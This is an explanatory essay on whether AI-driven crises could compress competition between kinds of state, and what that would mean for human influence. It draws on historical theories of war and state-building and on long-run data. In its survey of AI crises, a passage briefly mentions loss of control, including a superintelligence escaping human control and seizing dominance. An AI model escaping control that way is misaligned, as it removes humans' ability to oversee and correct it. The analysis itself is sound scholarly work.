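# Crises, competition between states, and human influence during the AI transition

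## How a crisis could speed up competition between kinds of state

States differ in how they raise money, organize armed force and make decisions. They compete in war and trade, and over the centuries some of these arrangements have spread while others have died out. Scholars have long debated why, and many, including the sociologist Charles Tilly, treat war as a central cause. Researchers and policy institutes now describe ways artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a war, an attack or an economic collapse serious enough to threaten a state's survival. The question is whether such a crisis would change states as much in a few years as ordinary competition does over generations, and whether the states that emerged from it would still need their people and answer to them.

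### State forms and how they spread

A state form is the way a state raises revenue, organizes force and makes decisions, together with the people whose cooperation this requires. Several state forms competed in late medieval Europe. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, contrasts the sovereign territorial state, such as France, with the Hanseatic League, an association of northern European trading towns. In a territorial state, the ruler claimed final authority over everyone inside a border, and so could standardize coins and weights and commit the whole country to a treaty. The League had no recognized borders and no clear sovereign. It often went to war, against Denmark, England, Holland and Sweden among others, but it could not stop member towns from enjoying the benefits of membership without contributing their share. Foreign rulers had little reason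 to trust a body that could not hold its members to an agreement, and at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 the princes refused to recognize it.

Institutional selection is the spread of some state forms and the decline of others because of how they perform in competition. In elimination, one state conquers or absorbs another, as territorial rulers did when they encroached on the League's towns. In copying, the weaker state survives but changes its form. German princes adopted the administrative methods and legal framework of territorial states, and some League towns put themselves under a prince's protection. In reform under threat, rulers rebuild their own institutions because they fear losing, with or without a foreign model. Such reform can fail, as it largely did in the Italian city-states, whose elites tried to turn them into territorial states. Guilds, nobles, clergy and subject towns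 kept their own legal powers, and merchants still paid duties on goods in transit within Italy.

These outcomes count as selection only if the form of state helped to cause them. Historians have also blamed the decline of the League and the Italian cities on new trade routes, better ocean-going ships and, in the League's case, the migration of herring, which would have hurt a trading power under any constitution. Spruyt accepts that such causes mattered but argues that institutions did too, because wealth and size are poor predictors of which states won. Around the middle of the fifteenth century, Venice and its mainland had 60 percent more revenue than France, and many tiny German principalities outlived far richer cities. This is a fair argument against a purely material explanation, but it rests on a handful of cases from one continent, so it is hard to say how much of the outcome was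 luck.

The process was slow. All three forms were established by the early fourteenth century, but the territorial state did not clearly pull ahead until about the middle of the seventeenth. No single defeat ended the League, and the Italian city-states survived until Napoleon absorbed them.

### What a crisis might change

Here, a crisis is a period in which a government's or a state's survival seems at stake and officials suspend or rush ordinary procedures. A stock market fall that a central bank handles by its usual methods does not qualify. Compression is the claim that a crisis changes the form of the state in years, when ordinary competition would take generations to make the same change. An emergency power that lapses when the emergency ends does not support the claim, because it leaves the form of the state as it was. Nor does a change that competition would never have favored,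 which is a diversion however fast it happens.

The twentieth century gives some reason to think that a crisis can speed up competition between kinds of state. *Why does Democratization Occur in Waves?*, a paper from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), dates spurts of democratization to the years from the 1890s to 1920, from 1935 to 1945 and from 1975 onward. It counts the world wars among the outside shocks that help to explain such waves. It also identifies retreats from 1920 to 1935 and from 1945 to about 1970, which suggest that rapid change may not last. Democracy is also only one part of a state's form.

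A crisis could speed selection in four ways, and they do not all push in the same direction.

**A crisis could make contests between states more frequent or more decisive.** More frequent contests make selection more reliable, while a single decisive contest makes it faster but leaves more to luck. Suppose one kind of state has a 55 percent chance of winning any contest with a rival. It will win a majority of 101 separate contests about 84 percent of the time, but if a single contest decides the outcome, it will lose 45 percent of the time.

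Much of the writing on AI concerns the decisive kind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) examine the fear that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the world. AGI here means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. If one country dominated the world, competition between states would largely stop, and no later contest would correct a bad result.

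**Fewer people can block a decision.** Parliaments, courts, ministries and allies normally slow a government down. Crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination", according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes something like this in six runs of a crisis exercise at the research organization RAND. Participants, advising an imaginary US president, heard that China had launched a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that a leading American company believed it had reached AGI and wanted government support. Their advice depended on what they believed about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favored an aggressive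 response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal processes. Those more worried about safety leaned toward an understanding with China. Advice in an exercise is weak evidence of what a real government would do.

Weaker vetoes can also make restraint easier. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and that the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks and a new international board to monitor financial stability. They hope an AI crisis might lead to similar measures for AI, provided governments have already prepared institutions and draft agreements.

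**A crisis can make states copy their rivals faster.** A government that watches a rival prosper cannot easily tell whether the rival's institutions are the reason. A great war or a sudden collapse appears to show governments which institutions work. Gunitsky (2014) argues in *From Shocks to Waves* that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states set off waves of democracy, fascism and communism in the twentieth century. The winners imposed regimes on some countries and drew others in through trade and patronage, and still others imitated whatever seemed to work. Gunitsky's statistical tests suggest that domestic conditions do not explain the link between the shifts and the waves.

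However, states that imitate others can misjudge which kind of regime will last. Fascism spread in the late 1930s, a few years before the leading fascist states lost a world war. Fast copying speeds up the spread of a kind of regime whether or not it would have survived longer competition.

**Old institutions are destroyed.** Unlike a suspended veto, which can return with peace, a conquered state's assembly or a bankrupt regime's tax office may never return. The groups that relied on it then lose the means to resist whatever comes next. Napoleon's conquest of the Italian city-states settled in a few years what local elites had failed to settle in generations. But what replaces the old institutions depends on who is there to build new ones, and the state may simply collapse.

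### The crises that AI could bring about

An AI-driven crisis is one whose main cause or main weapon is AI. The literature discusses five kinds: war between AI powers, an AI-enabled attack, a collapse of wages and the tax base, a financial crash, and loss of control over an AI system.

Most theories of selection are based on wars, and a war between AI powers is the crisis that would resemble them most closely. Fear could start such a war even if there were no real advantage to fight over. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. A state that expects to fall behind for good also has a motive to strike early, and Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework for judging when that motive would be strong. Analysts disagree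 about how large an advantage AI would give. Some worry that it could undo nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures would defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence.

An AI-enabled attack could come from a foreign state, a criminal group or plotters inside a government. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues include in their scenarios a coup that combines mass propaganda, faked messages from national leaders and cyberattacks on state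 infrastructure. Such an attack would act mainly through the second of the four ways, by giving officials a reason to bypass ordinary checks.

The case for a collapse of wages and the tax base starts from a fact about European budgets: governments there tax labor more heavily than capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, work out what follows when machines take over tasks from people. With public spending and everything else held constant as shares of the economy, the deficit changes by

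Δb = −(τ_L − τ_K) Δs_L

where b is the deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added (the economy's total income), s_L is labor's share of that income, and τ_L and τ_K are the tax rates on labor and capital. If labor pays 20 points more than capital, each point that labor's share falls adds a fifth of a point to the deficit.

In their main scenario for the European Union, automation raises output by 12 percent, yet the deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added. The deficit grows almost entirely because income shifts from labor to capital, which is taxed more lightly. Spending on public services could offset this only if it shrank as a share of the economy, and in this scenario it doesn't, because governments meet the demand for more services as people get richer. If governments instead hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Where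 foreigners own the capital, however, the deficit can rise even if services are held fixed.

Pressure on this scale is a matter for ordinary budget politics and far from a collapse, since wages rise in the main version of the model and everyone keeps a job by assumption. A fiscal crisis would require a much larger loss of paid work than Bastani and colleagues consider, or a government already too deep in debt to absorb a smaller loss.

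Debt also makes a financial crash plausible. The Bank of England estimates that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds issued by investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others. Governments' own debts leave them less able to respond. In the same report, however, the Bank judges that the British financial system has so far been resilient. A crash also might not speed up competition between kinds of state, since the crash of 2007–08 changed how governments supervise banks much more than it changed the states themselves.

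Loss of control over an AI system could vary widely in severity. Power grids or payment systems that run on AI could fail, possibly in many countries at once if they depend on the same few suppliers. The Bank of England notes that recent incidents have illustrated how hard AI agents are to control, alone or in groups. Rendall and colleagues consider the gravest possibility to be a superintelligence that escapes human control altogether and itself takes the dominant position that states were racing for. Theories of competition between states are of little help in understanding that outcome, because the winner would not be a state.

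### Explicit and implicit human influence

Human influence is people's power over what states do. Some of it is explicit and works through votes, courts and law. For example, a court can force a government to withdraw a decree. The rest is implicit and comes from the state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its people employed and reasonably content, even if it never holds an election.

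Oil states are the usual example of what happens when a state needs its citizens less. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the use of AI, compares a future state funded by AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn much of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' labor. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. The comparison is more useful for showing that people who receive money from a ruler have less bargaining power than people who supply it.

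The two kinds of influence can move in opposite directions in an emergency. A government at war may postpone elections and censor the press while needing its people's labor and taxes more than ever, which gives the public something to bargain with later. An AI-driven crisis might reduce both kinds at once, if officials suspended ordinary checks while machines did the emergency work. The crisis would then abruptly cause the kind of loss that some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the work that economies, states and cultures depend on.

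No AI-driven crisis has yet remade a state, so all the evidence on these questions is indirect. The historical evidence consists of theories of how war shapes states, long-run data on which states survived, histories of the two world wars and their aftermath, and records of other mobilizations, including failed ones. The evidence about the present and future consists of arguments about what AI would change, observations of how governments have behaved since 2022, and studies of emergency rule.

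## Theories of how war selects state forms

Most theories of how war shapes states are based on the history of Europe, where many small powers fought one another for centuries and far fewer survived. The theories broadly agree that the survivors were good at raising money. They disagree about how much of this ability came from war, and about whether rulers had to give their subjects anything in return for the money.

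### War, taxes and bargaining

In the best-known theory, European states were a by-product of war. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compares early rulers to racketeers, who charge people for protection against dangers they have often created themselves. These rulers wanted to defeat their rivals, and states developed in steps from that effort, though none of the rulers had set out to build one.

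Lords who won control of a large territory needed men, weapons, food and money for the next war, and they took them from its inhabitants. To do so regularly, they had to defeat, buy off or absorb the local magnates who would otherwise have kept the revenue. They also needed tax offices, courts, police and accountants, and a standing army needed suppliers and its own bureaucracy. These organizations outlived the war and made the next round of taxation easier.

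Rulers rarely had enough money on hand, so they borrowed. In 1522 Francis I of France, who had just lost Milan, borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent. The French national debt had reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by 1715, equal to about eighteen years of royal revenue. Taxes rose with the debts and seldom fell back to their old levels. British taxes went from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars.

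People resisted all this, and Tilly thinks their resistance explains much of what later restrained European governments. Where ordinary people fought back hard, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited how rulers could tax and wage war. Popular revolt achieved most when part of the ruling class joined it. The gentry's mobilization against Charles I gave the English Revolution of 1640 a far greater effect on political institutions than any of the rebellions under the Tudors. On this account, people gained explicit influence because they already had implicit influence, since they could withhold things the ruler needed.

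The economic historian Frederic Lane, on whom Tilly draws, used the word "tribute" for the taxes a government collects beyond what it spends on protection. If a prince can hold off foreign enemies and keep order at home for 50 units of money but collects 75 in taxes, the tribute is 25. A monarch who owns the government will push the tribute as high as possible, while citizens who control it will keep both the costs and the tribute down. War can explain why a government is able to collect 75, but who keeps the 25 depends on the bargain between the ruler and the ruled.

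The bargain between rulers and their people depends on where rulers get the means of war. Many states that formed in the twentieth century received weapons, training and guaranteed borders from a foreign power. Their governments did not have to struggle with their own people for the means to fight, so they conceded less, and their armies often became more powerful than any other organization in the country. Tilly had clients of the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, but his reasoning applies to any military strength that a ruler can obtain without the public's cooperation.

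Tilly later distinguished a coercive path to the modern state from a capital-rich one. In regions with few towns and little trade, such as Russia and Brandenburg-Prussia, rulers relied on landlords to extract soldiers and food from the peasants. In Venice, Genoa and the Dutch Republic, rulers could borrow from merchants and hire soldiers, and the merchants dominated the government. France and England combined large populations with plenty of capital, and their kind of state eventually prevailed over the other two.

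States on the coercive path needed more officials for the same result. Goods that pass a customs post are easy to tax, whereas land and peasant households are hard to assess. Prussia had a small population and a poor economy but tried to match the armies of much larger neighbors, and in doing so it militarized and bureaucratized much of German social life. Holland, by contrast, raised high taxes with a small tax administration.

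Tilly calls the sequence idealized and says the essay offers no evidence "worthy of the name". The theory also has a problem with timing, because Europeans had fought one another throughout the Middle Ages without building strong states. Something other than the frequency of war must have changed.

### Britain's fiscal-military state

Britain is the standard example of a fiscal-military state, one built around heavy taxing and borrowing to pay for permanent armed forces. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989) described an eighteenth-century English government that spent most of its revenue on the army, the navy and the interest on war loans. The book did much to overturn the view that the English state of that period was small, weak and decentralized compared with France. Historians tended to hold that view until about 1975, according to a review in The New York Review of Books.

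Britain fought France repeatedly between 1689 and 1815. The volume in which Innes's *The Domestic Face of the Military-Fiscal State* appeared attributes Britain's success to the highest taxes per head in Europe and an almost unlimited capacity to borrow. The taxes helped Britain borrow, because lenders accept lower interest when a reliable tax gives them reason to trust that a government will pay. A tax that yields £1 million a year covers the interest on £10 million of debt at 10 percent, or on £25 million at 4 percent. A government with good credit could therefore field a much larger force for the same yearly tax.

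Much of the money came from the excise, a tax on goods such as beer that officials collected from producers. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick describe the Excise as an early bureaucracy. Its officers entered by examination, and by 1725 they made up a third of all government officials. They owed their loyalty to the Crown rather than their region. Their work took technical skill, since they had to measure the contents of casks and keep exact accounts. According to the history site Weapons and Warfare, there were 2,500 revenue officers of all kinds in 1690 and more than 8,000 in the following century.

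This looks like a case of compression. William of Orange invaded England in 1688, James II fled, and the new government was soon at war with Louis XIV. Brewer agrees that the fiscal-military state came out of that crisis, but argues that it had to use existing institutions. England had centralized between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, had stayed out of the major European wars from the mid-fifteenth century to the late seventeenth, and had avoided building a large administration of venal officeholders, people who had bought their posts.

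England's long absence from major wars is hard to reconcile with any theory in which more war means a stronger state. French kings sold offices to raise war money quickly, and their successors then had to work through officials who owned their jobs and could not easily be dismissed. England had less need for such measures, so it had fewer of them to undo when it began to fight on a large scale. It had also escaped several earlier crises before the crisis of 1688 brought rapid change.

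Some later historians have qualified Brewer's account, arguing that the British state was less powerful than it looks from its tax records because it depended on private contractors and local interests it did not control.

### Free riding, trust and imitation

Spruyt accepts that war enlarged governments but denies that it explains why territorial states outlasted city-leagues and city-states. Saying that territorial states were better at war doesn't explain why they were better. They did not start out richer, as Venice's revenue showed, or stronger. By some estimates Genoa could raise 40,000 men in 1295, while the French standing army after the Hundred Years War numbered about 14,000. In 1377 a league of southern German cities defeated the Holy Roman Emperor's forces.

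Spruyt gives three reasons why the territorial state nevertheless won. One is that it was better at stopping free riding, in which members of a group enjoy its benefits without contributing. This was as important for the economy as for war. A medieval merchant dealt with coins from hundreds of mints and with weights and measures that changed from town to town, often because the local lord profited from the confusion. Everyone would have gained from common standards, but each lord and town gained more by keeping its own. French kings cut the number of mints from about 300 to 30 by the early fourteenth century. The Hanseatic League tried to standardize its currencies and failed, because no town had the authority to make the others comply.

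Another advantage was that kings could make promises on behalf of their subjects and keep them. In 1437 the League's Prussian towns refused to sign a peace treaty with England, yet the League insisted that they still receive the concessions England had made in it. English negotiators later asked for a list of member towns so that they would know which ships could claim trading privileges. The League refused because it feared that the English would make separate deals with its members. When England complained of piracy, the League replied that it had no control over individual towns.

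Lastly, people copied or joined territorial states without first being defeated, and rulers preferred to deal with others organized like themselves. Recognition by other rulers could matter more than strength. At Westphalia, princes who refused to deal with the Hanseatic League accepted Bremen, Hamburg and Lübeck as individual cities.

The Italian city-states help to separate these causes. They were nearly as divided internally as the League, but they had borders and a dominant city that could sign a treaty for the whole, and they lasted about a century and a half longer. This fits the view that unreliable promises did more immediate harm than internal division. But two types of state are too few to prove it, and the Dutch Republic doesn't fit easily. It had no formal sovereign, yet it was a leading power of the seventeenth century, with about as many people as Venice. Spruyt replies that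 Amsterdam paid so much of the revenue that it ran the country in practice.

Spruyt disagrees with Tilly less than it first appears, because he also thinks that unity and an integrated economy were necessary for success in war. Their disagreement matters most for how quickly state forms change. A great war can quickly settle which form prevails if states spread mainly by conquest, but it may do little to speed up the process if they spread because merchants, towns and foreign governments gradually learn whom to trust, since a government earns that trust by keeping its promises for years.

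### When money decides wars

Neither theory explains why centuries of medieval warfare produced so few strong states. Gennaioli and Voth argue in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015) that war built states only once victory depended on money. Gunpowder brought about that change. Cannon could destroy medieval walls within hours, so engineers designed low, thick fortifications that could withstand them but were enormously expensive. Sieges became more common, and drilled standing armies replaced forces that a king called up for a season. Historians call these changes the Military Revolution.

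In their model, two rulers each begin with a country where local nobles collect and keep the taxes. A ruler can take over tax collection district by district, but has to crush or buy off the noble in each. He starts with the weakest opponents, so each further district costs more. The total cost of raising revenue R is cR², where c is higher in a country with deeper religious, ethnic or regional divisions. Poland, whose assembly of nobles could act only unanimously, would have a high c.

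The ruler pays this cost at the start and then collects R in each of two later periods. Without war, he maximizes 2R − cR², which gives R = 1/c. A divided country therefore has a weaker state even in peace.

Now suppose that war breaks out with probability θ. Each ruler spends the first period's revenue on fighting, and the winner takes both countries' revenue in the second. In the simpler version of the model, the home ruler's chance of winning is

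p = ½ + λ(R_H − R_F)

where R_H and R_F are the revenues of the home and foreign rulers, and λ is the weight of money in deciding the war. If λ is zero, the war is a coin toss however rich either side may be.

War changes the value of a tax system in opposite directions. In peace the ruler enjoys each unit of revenue twice. In a war between equals he spends it once on the army and has an even chance of losing it afterwards, so on average he keeps half a unit where he would have had two. War thus wipes out three quarters of the reward for building a state. On the other side, revenue improves the chance of winning, and with it the chance of taking the enemy's revenue too. Putting these together gives each ruler's best choice:

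R = (1 − ¾θ) / (c − θλ)

This is higher than the peacetime figure of 1/c only if λ is greater than ¾c. Below that threshold, the danger of war discourages rulers from building states, because the revenue from a well-run treasury would mainly go to a conqueror. The threshold is higher for a divided country, so when λ falls between the two thresholds, war strengthens the cohesive state and weakens the divided one.

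The following table gives an example with invented numbers. The chance of war is 50 percent, and centralizing costs the divided country 10 percent more. Revenue is shown as a percentage of what the cohesive ruler would raise in peace.

| Weight of money in war (λ) | Cohesive country's revenue | Divided country's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No danger of war | 100 | 91 |
| 0.3 | 74 | 66 |
| 0.8 | 104 | 89 |
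| 0.9 | 114 | 96 |

When the weight of money is 0.3, both rulers build less than they would in peace. At 0.8, the cohesive ruler builds more than in peace, while the divided ruler still builds less. At 0.9, both build more, but the gap between them is wider than at the lower weights. If the cohesive country also fights more effectively for the same money, the divided ruler may cut back as the weight of money rises further, since the war is probably lost anyway. Gennaioli and Voth describe such rulers as rationally dropping out of the competition.

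The importance of money in winning wars also affects who starts them. When money matters little, the poorer ruler has a reason to attack because he has a fair chance of capturing a rich neighbor's revenue, so wars tend to break up large concentrations of wealth. When money matters a lot, the richer ruler attacks, and wars concentrate wealth further. In between, both sides may prefer peace.

The thresholds should not be taken literally, because they come from a formula in which extra revenue always adds the same amount to the chance of victory. With a more standard formula, in which the ratio of the two revenues matters, the danger of war strengthens evenly matched states only when λ is above 3, and Gennaioli and Voth cannot show that the model always has a stable solution at such values. Their example of China's Warring States period is also doubtful. They list it among the times when constant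 war failed to produce centralized states, but it ended when the Qin unified China under a centralized bureaucracy. The general argument is more convincing than the exact thresholds, and their data on European battles suggest that money came to matter more after about 1650.

### Whether defense is a shared good

The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, who developed an influential earlier model, conclude more simply that the threat of war encourages state-building wherever it arises. As Gennaioli and Voth describe it, their model treats defense as a public good in which everyone has a common interest. An invasion would hurt all groups in a country, so when the danger grows, groups that normally quarrel over taxes can agree to pay for a stronger state. Besley and Persson also found that countries with a more warlike past have greater fiscal capacity today.

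Gennaioli and Voth object that most wars between 1600 and 1800 served the glory and ambition of princes. A noble in a border province might lose little if one king replaced another, but would certainly lose if his own king took over the taxes he collected. In their model, foreign danger therefore does not reduce domestic opposition. They also point out that rulers choose whether to fight, and that a ruler with a strong state is more likely to do so. Past wars could then be linked to present tax systems because strong states started more wars, rather than because war strengthened states.

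A foreign threat sometimes unites a country, and Gennaioli and Voth acknowledge that they exclude this possibility to keep the mathematics manageable. Besley and Persson's assumption, however, cannot easily explain why some states that faced constant danger grew weaker, as Poland did until its neighbors annexed all of its territory.

The choice between them also affects what people can expect in return for their support. A government can ask for consent if defense is a shared good, and has a reason to seek it from everyone whose contribution it needs, but if war is the ruler's private venture, it has to pay or coerce those who stand in its way. In an extension of their model, Gennaioli and Voth let rulers accept limits on their power, such as an assembly that guarantees local power holders a share of the revenue. These limits reduce resistance to centralization, so when money matters greatly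 in war, rulers who need a strong state also gain from accepting them.

That result is hopeful, but the people who gain a voice are those who could have blocked tax collection. The model holds the number of soldiers fixed, so ordinary people have nothing to bargain with. Gennaioli and Voth note that the mass armies after the French Revolution required political changes their theory does not cover.

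### Why choices made in a crisis can last

None of these theories depends on any particular moment, but Tilly observes that after 1648 the European state system changed in spurts, when the powers met after a widespread war to settle its terms, redraw borders and decide who would rule. There were usually fewer states after a large war than before it.

Political scientists call such a moment a critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a period, short compared with the legacy it leaves, in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. It need not produce any change. If leaders could have rebuilt a constitution but chose to restore the old one, the juncture was still critical.

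Hillel Soifer's *The Causal Logic of Critical Junctures* (2012) distinguishes permissive conditions, which make change possible, from productive conditions, which determine what the change will be. A defeat or a revolution may loosen the constraints that normally hold institutions in place, but the opportunity passes if nobody has the means or the plan to build something new. In England in 1688, the fall of James II and the war with France made a new settlement possible. Its form depended on a Parliament able to vote taxes, a centralized administration and people with money to lend. Without these, the same crisis would have had a different outcome.

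Choices made at such a time can persist for reasons that have little to do with their quality. A tax office costs much more to set up than to keep running. Its employees and the people who hold bonds backed by its revenue will defend it. Bondholders in eighteenth-century Britain, for example, had a direct stake in the taxes that paid their interest, whatever they thought of the war that had created the debt. Other people adjust their plans to the tax office, until getting rid of it would be harder than keeping it. Tilly makes a similar argument, that the more expensive an activity is, the more organization it leaves behind.

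The theory is easy to abuse, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick out a turning point in hindsight. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore ask for evidence that decision-makers had another realistic option and nearly took it. Spruyt has a related objection to economic theories of institutions, which often assume that an institution exists because it is useful. He proposes comparing each institution with alternatives that existed at the same time.

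### How fast selection can work

A simple calculation gives a sense of the speeds involved. It is an illustration, and the rates in it are invented. Suppose one form of state grows relative to another at a rate s a year. When the growing form has a 10 percent share, the ratio between the two is 1 to 9, and when it has 90 percent, the ratio is 9 to 1. The ratio has grown 81-fold, which takes

t = ln(81) / s

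years, or about 4.4 divided by s. At 1 percent a year, the change takes about 440 years, which is not far from the pace of the contest that Spruyt describes. At 50 percent a year it takes about 9. For a crisis to compress centuries into a decade, it would have to make selection some fifty times stronger.

How it could do so depends on what s consists of. Suppose each state fights a decisive contest f times a year against an opponent picked at random, and the loser adopts the winner's form. If the better form beats the other with probability p, then

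s = f(2p − 1)

If each state fights one contest every ten years and the better form has a 55 percent chance of winning, s is 1 percent a year. If a crisis makes contests ten times as frequent and changes nothing else, the takeover still takes about 44 years. For s to reach 50 percent a year, every state would have to fight a decisive contest every year, and the better form would have to win three out of four.

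If p is exactly one half, s is zero and wars favor neither form, however many there are. A crisis therefore speeds up selection for a trait only if it helps decide who wins. Gennaioli and Voth's λ, which theorists of conflict call the decisiveness parameter, measures how much revenue affects who wins. In the ratio version of their model, a state with twice its rival's revenue and an army of the same size wins half of its wars if λ is 0, two thirds if it is 1 and eight ninths if it is 3. In a crisis that turns on surprise or a single weapon, good tax collection might matter very little, and the states that survived would be no better at it than those that fell.

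Luck also matters more when there are few competitors. If ten of 100 states have the better form, and it has a 55 percent chance of winning each contest, it takes over the whole system about 87 percent of the time. If one of ten states has it, the starting share is the same, but it takes over only 21 percent of the time and otherwise dies out. Raising its chance in each contest to 75 percent would let it take over the ten-state system about two-thirds of the time, but even Britain, Prussia and Russia, among the most successful military powers of their age, lost a fair share of their battles. A crisis that a handful of great powers settle among themselves is closer to the ten-state case.

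Finally, a crisis rewards methods that win quickly, which may not be the ones that would win a longer contest. Tilly notes that rulers who needed money in the short run could conquer, sell their property or seize the wealth of those who had it. Only in the long run did they need regular taxes and good relations with lenders. During the Seven Years War, Frederick the Great took enough from occupied Saxony, Mecklenburg and Pomerania to cover between a third and a half of the cost of the war. If good credit takes twenty years to give a state an advantage, it does not help that state in a two-year war.

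The same arithmetic shows how long the effects of a short-term advantage can last. Suppose a form of state gains on its rival at 50 percent a year during a four-year crisis, but falls behind at 1 percent a year in normal times. If it starts with a 10 percent share, it ends the crisis with about 45 percent. Ordinary competition would then take 200 years to return it to 10 percent.

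## What long-run data show about war and the survival of states

Researchers have tested these theories against records of battles, borders, taxes and armies, some of which go back nine centuries. The records can show whether the winners were states that taxed well and whether the losers disappeared. They are less useful for showing how quickly a state changed, because many of them measure each state only once every several years or decades.

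### Money and victory in Europe

The combined revenue of the major European powers grew from the equivalent of 214 tons of silver a year in 1500 to 4,400 tons around 1780. Gennaioli and Voth measure how heavily each state taxed its people by dividing its revenue per head by the daily urban wage. In England, the average person's annual tax rose from 1.5 days' wages to 15.5. In the Ottoman Empire, it fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland raised half as much revenue as England in 1500 and 5 percent as much in 1780.

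In their theory, war strengthens states only when money decides who wins, so they needed to show that money had become more decisive. They collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800 and compared the two sides' revenues. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time, and a larger advantage did not improve its chances. After 1650, it won more often than its opponent, and up to three times as often when the gap was wide.

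The contrast shrinks after accounting for population, allies and whether the battle took place at sea. With these controls, the estimated coefficient on money in a statistical model of the chance of victory rises from 0.45 before 1650 to 0.62 afterwards. By these estimates, if two sides would otherwise have an even chance, doubling one side's revenue raises its chance to about 62 percent before 1650 and 67 percent afterwards.

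Only 253 of the battles enter this comparison, and just 38 took place before 1650. The standard error of each estimate is about twice the difference between them, so the change could be due to chance. There is better evidence that money helped to win battles over the three centuries as a whole, while a larger population made no consistent difference. Battles are also an imperfect guide to who won wars. The soldier and statesman Roger Boyle said in the 1670s that there were twenty sieges for every battle.

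The theory also predicts that costly wars make states diverge, and the evidence for this is clearer. Gennaioli and Voth sort seventeen European states by how divided they were, based on area, ethnic or linguistic mix, and the number of separate states on their territory in 1300. Before 1650, the tax burden fell from one half-century to the next in 12.5 percent of cases in the divided states and never in the more cohesive ones. After 1650, it fell in 33 percent of cases in divided states and 12.5 percent in cohesive ones. Some rulers apparently responded to more expensive wars by giving up.

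Because strong states may choose to fight more, Gennaioli and Voth also look at wars among a state's neighbors, which the state did not start. States surrounded by frequent war fell behind in raising revenue before 1650, whether they were cohesive or divided, but after 1650 only the divided ones did. The model predicts this pattern, but the main regressions have 53 observations, and the measure of how much money matters has a single value for all of Europe in each half-century. That leaves about six values for estimating what changes as money matters more. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit their theory, not trying to establish cause.

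### The rise and fall of the mass army

Military service gives ordinary people much bargaining power only if the state wants very large numbers of soldiers. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, including 443 cases of a great power at war in a given year.

| Century | Average forces of a great power at war | Average share of its population |
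|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

For three centuries armies grew only about as fast as populations. Onorato and colleagues argue that supply was the limit. An army's food had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farms, and Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved by staying put. Railways made it possible to feed millions of men in one place, and the telegraph let generals command them. In the late twentieth century, guided weapons let states strike precisely from far away, which made huge armies less useful.

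They tested this by comparing the size of each country's wartime forces before and after 1789, 1859 and 1970. Many scholars think the French Revolution of 1789 made mass armies possible by inventing the idea of the nation in arms. In 1859 France became the first country to make major use of railways in a war, during its campaign in Italy. By about 1970 military planners had effective cruise missiles. The great powers' forces did not jump in size after 1789. After 1859 they were about 2 million larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970 they shrank by about 1.2 million, and the share fell by 2 points, roughly to its level before the railway.

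Much else changed around 1859, so the date alone is weak evidence of the effect of railways. A more direct test uses the length of each country's railway track. Each additional thousand kilometers was associated with about 44,000 more troops, and controlling for track length removed most of the 1859 jump in army size, as expected if railways caused it. But more than half of the jump in the share of the population serving in the military remained, so other causes may have contributed.

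Governments that wanted large armies might also have built more railways. Onorato and colleagues answer this objection with research by the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments facing foreign threats tended to nationalize their railways, and that nationalized networks then grew more slowly than private ones. They also compare the British army with the navy, which did not need trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 percent and the army by more than 1,200 percent. Growing wealth or patriotism should have enlarged both, although Britain would have needed soldiers more than sailors for the trenches of the Western Front in any case.

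The missile result is much weaker, as they acknowledge. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the powers that acquired cruise missiles were also acquiring nuclear and other long-range weapons. In the simplest version of the analysis, missiles have no statistically significant effect on army size. In the versions with more controls, they appear to reduce it by more than 3 million troops, more than the average great power had in its wartime forces in the twentieth century. Such a large figure suggests that the missile variable is picking up other changes. Leaving out the two world wars eliminates the missile effect, while the railway effect mostly remains.

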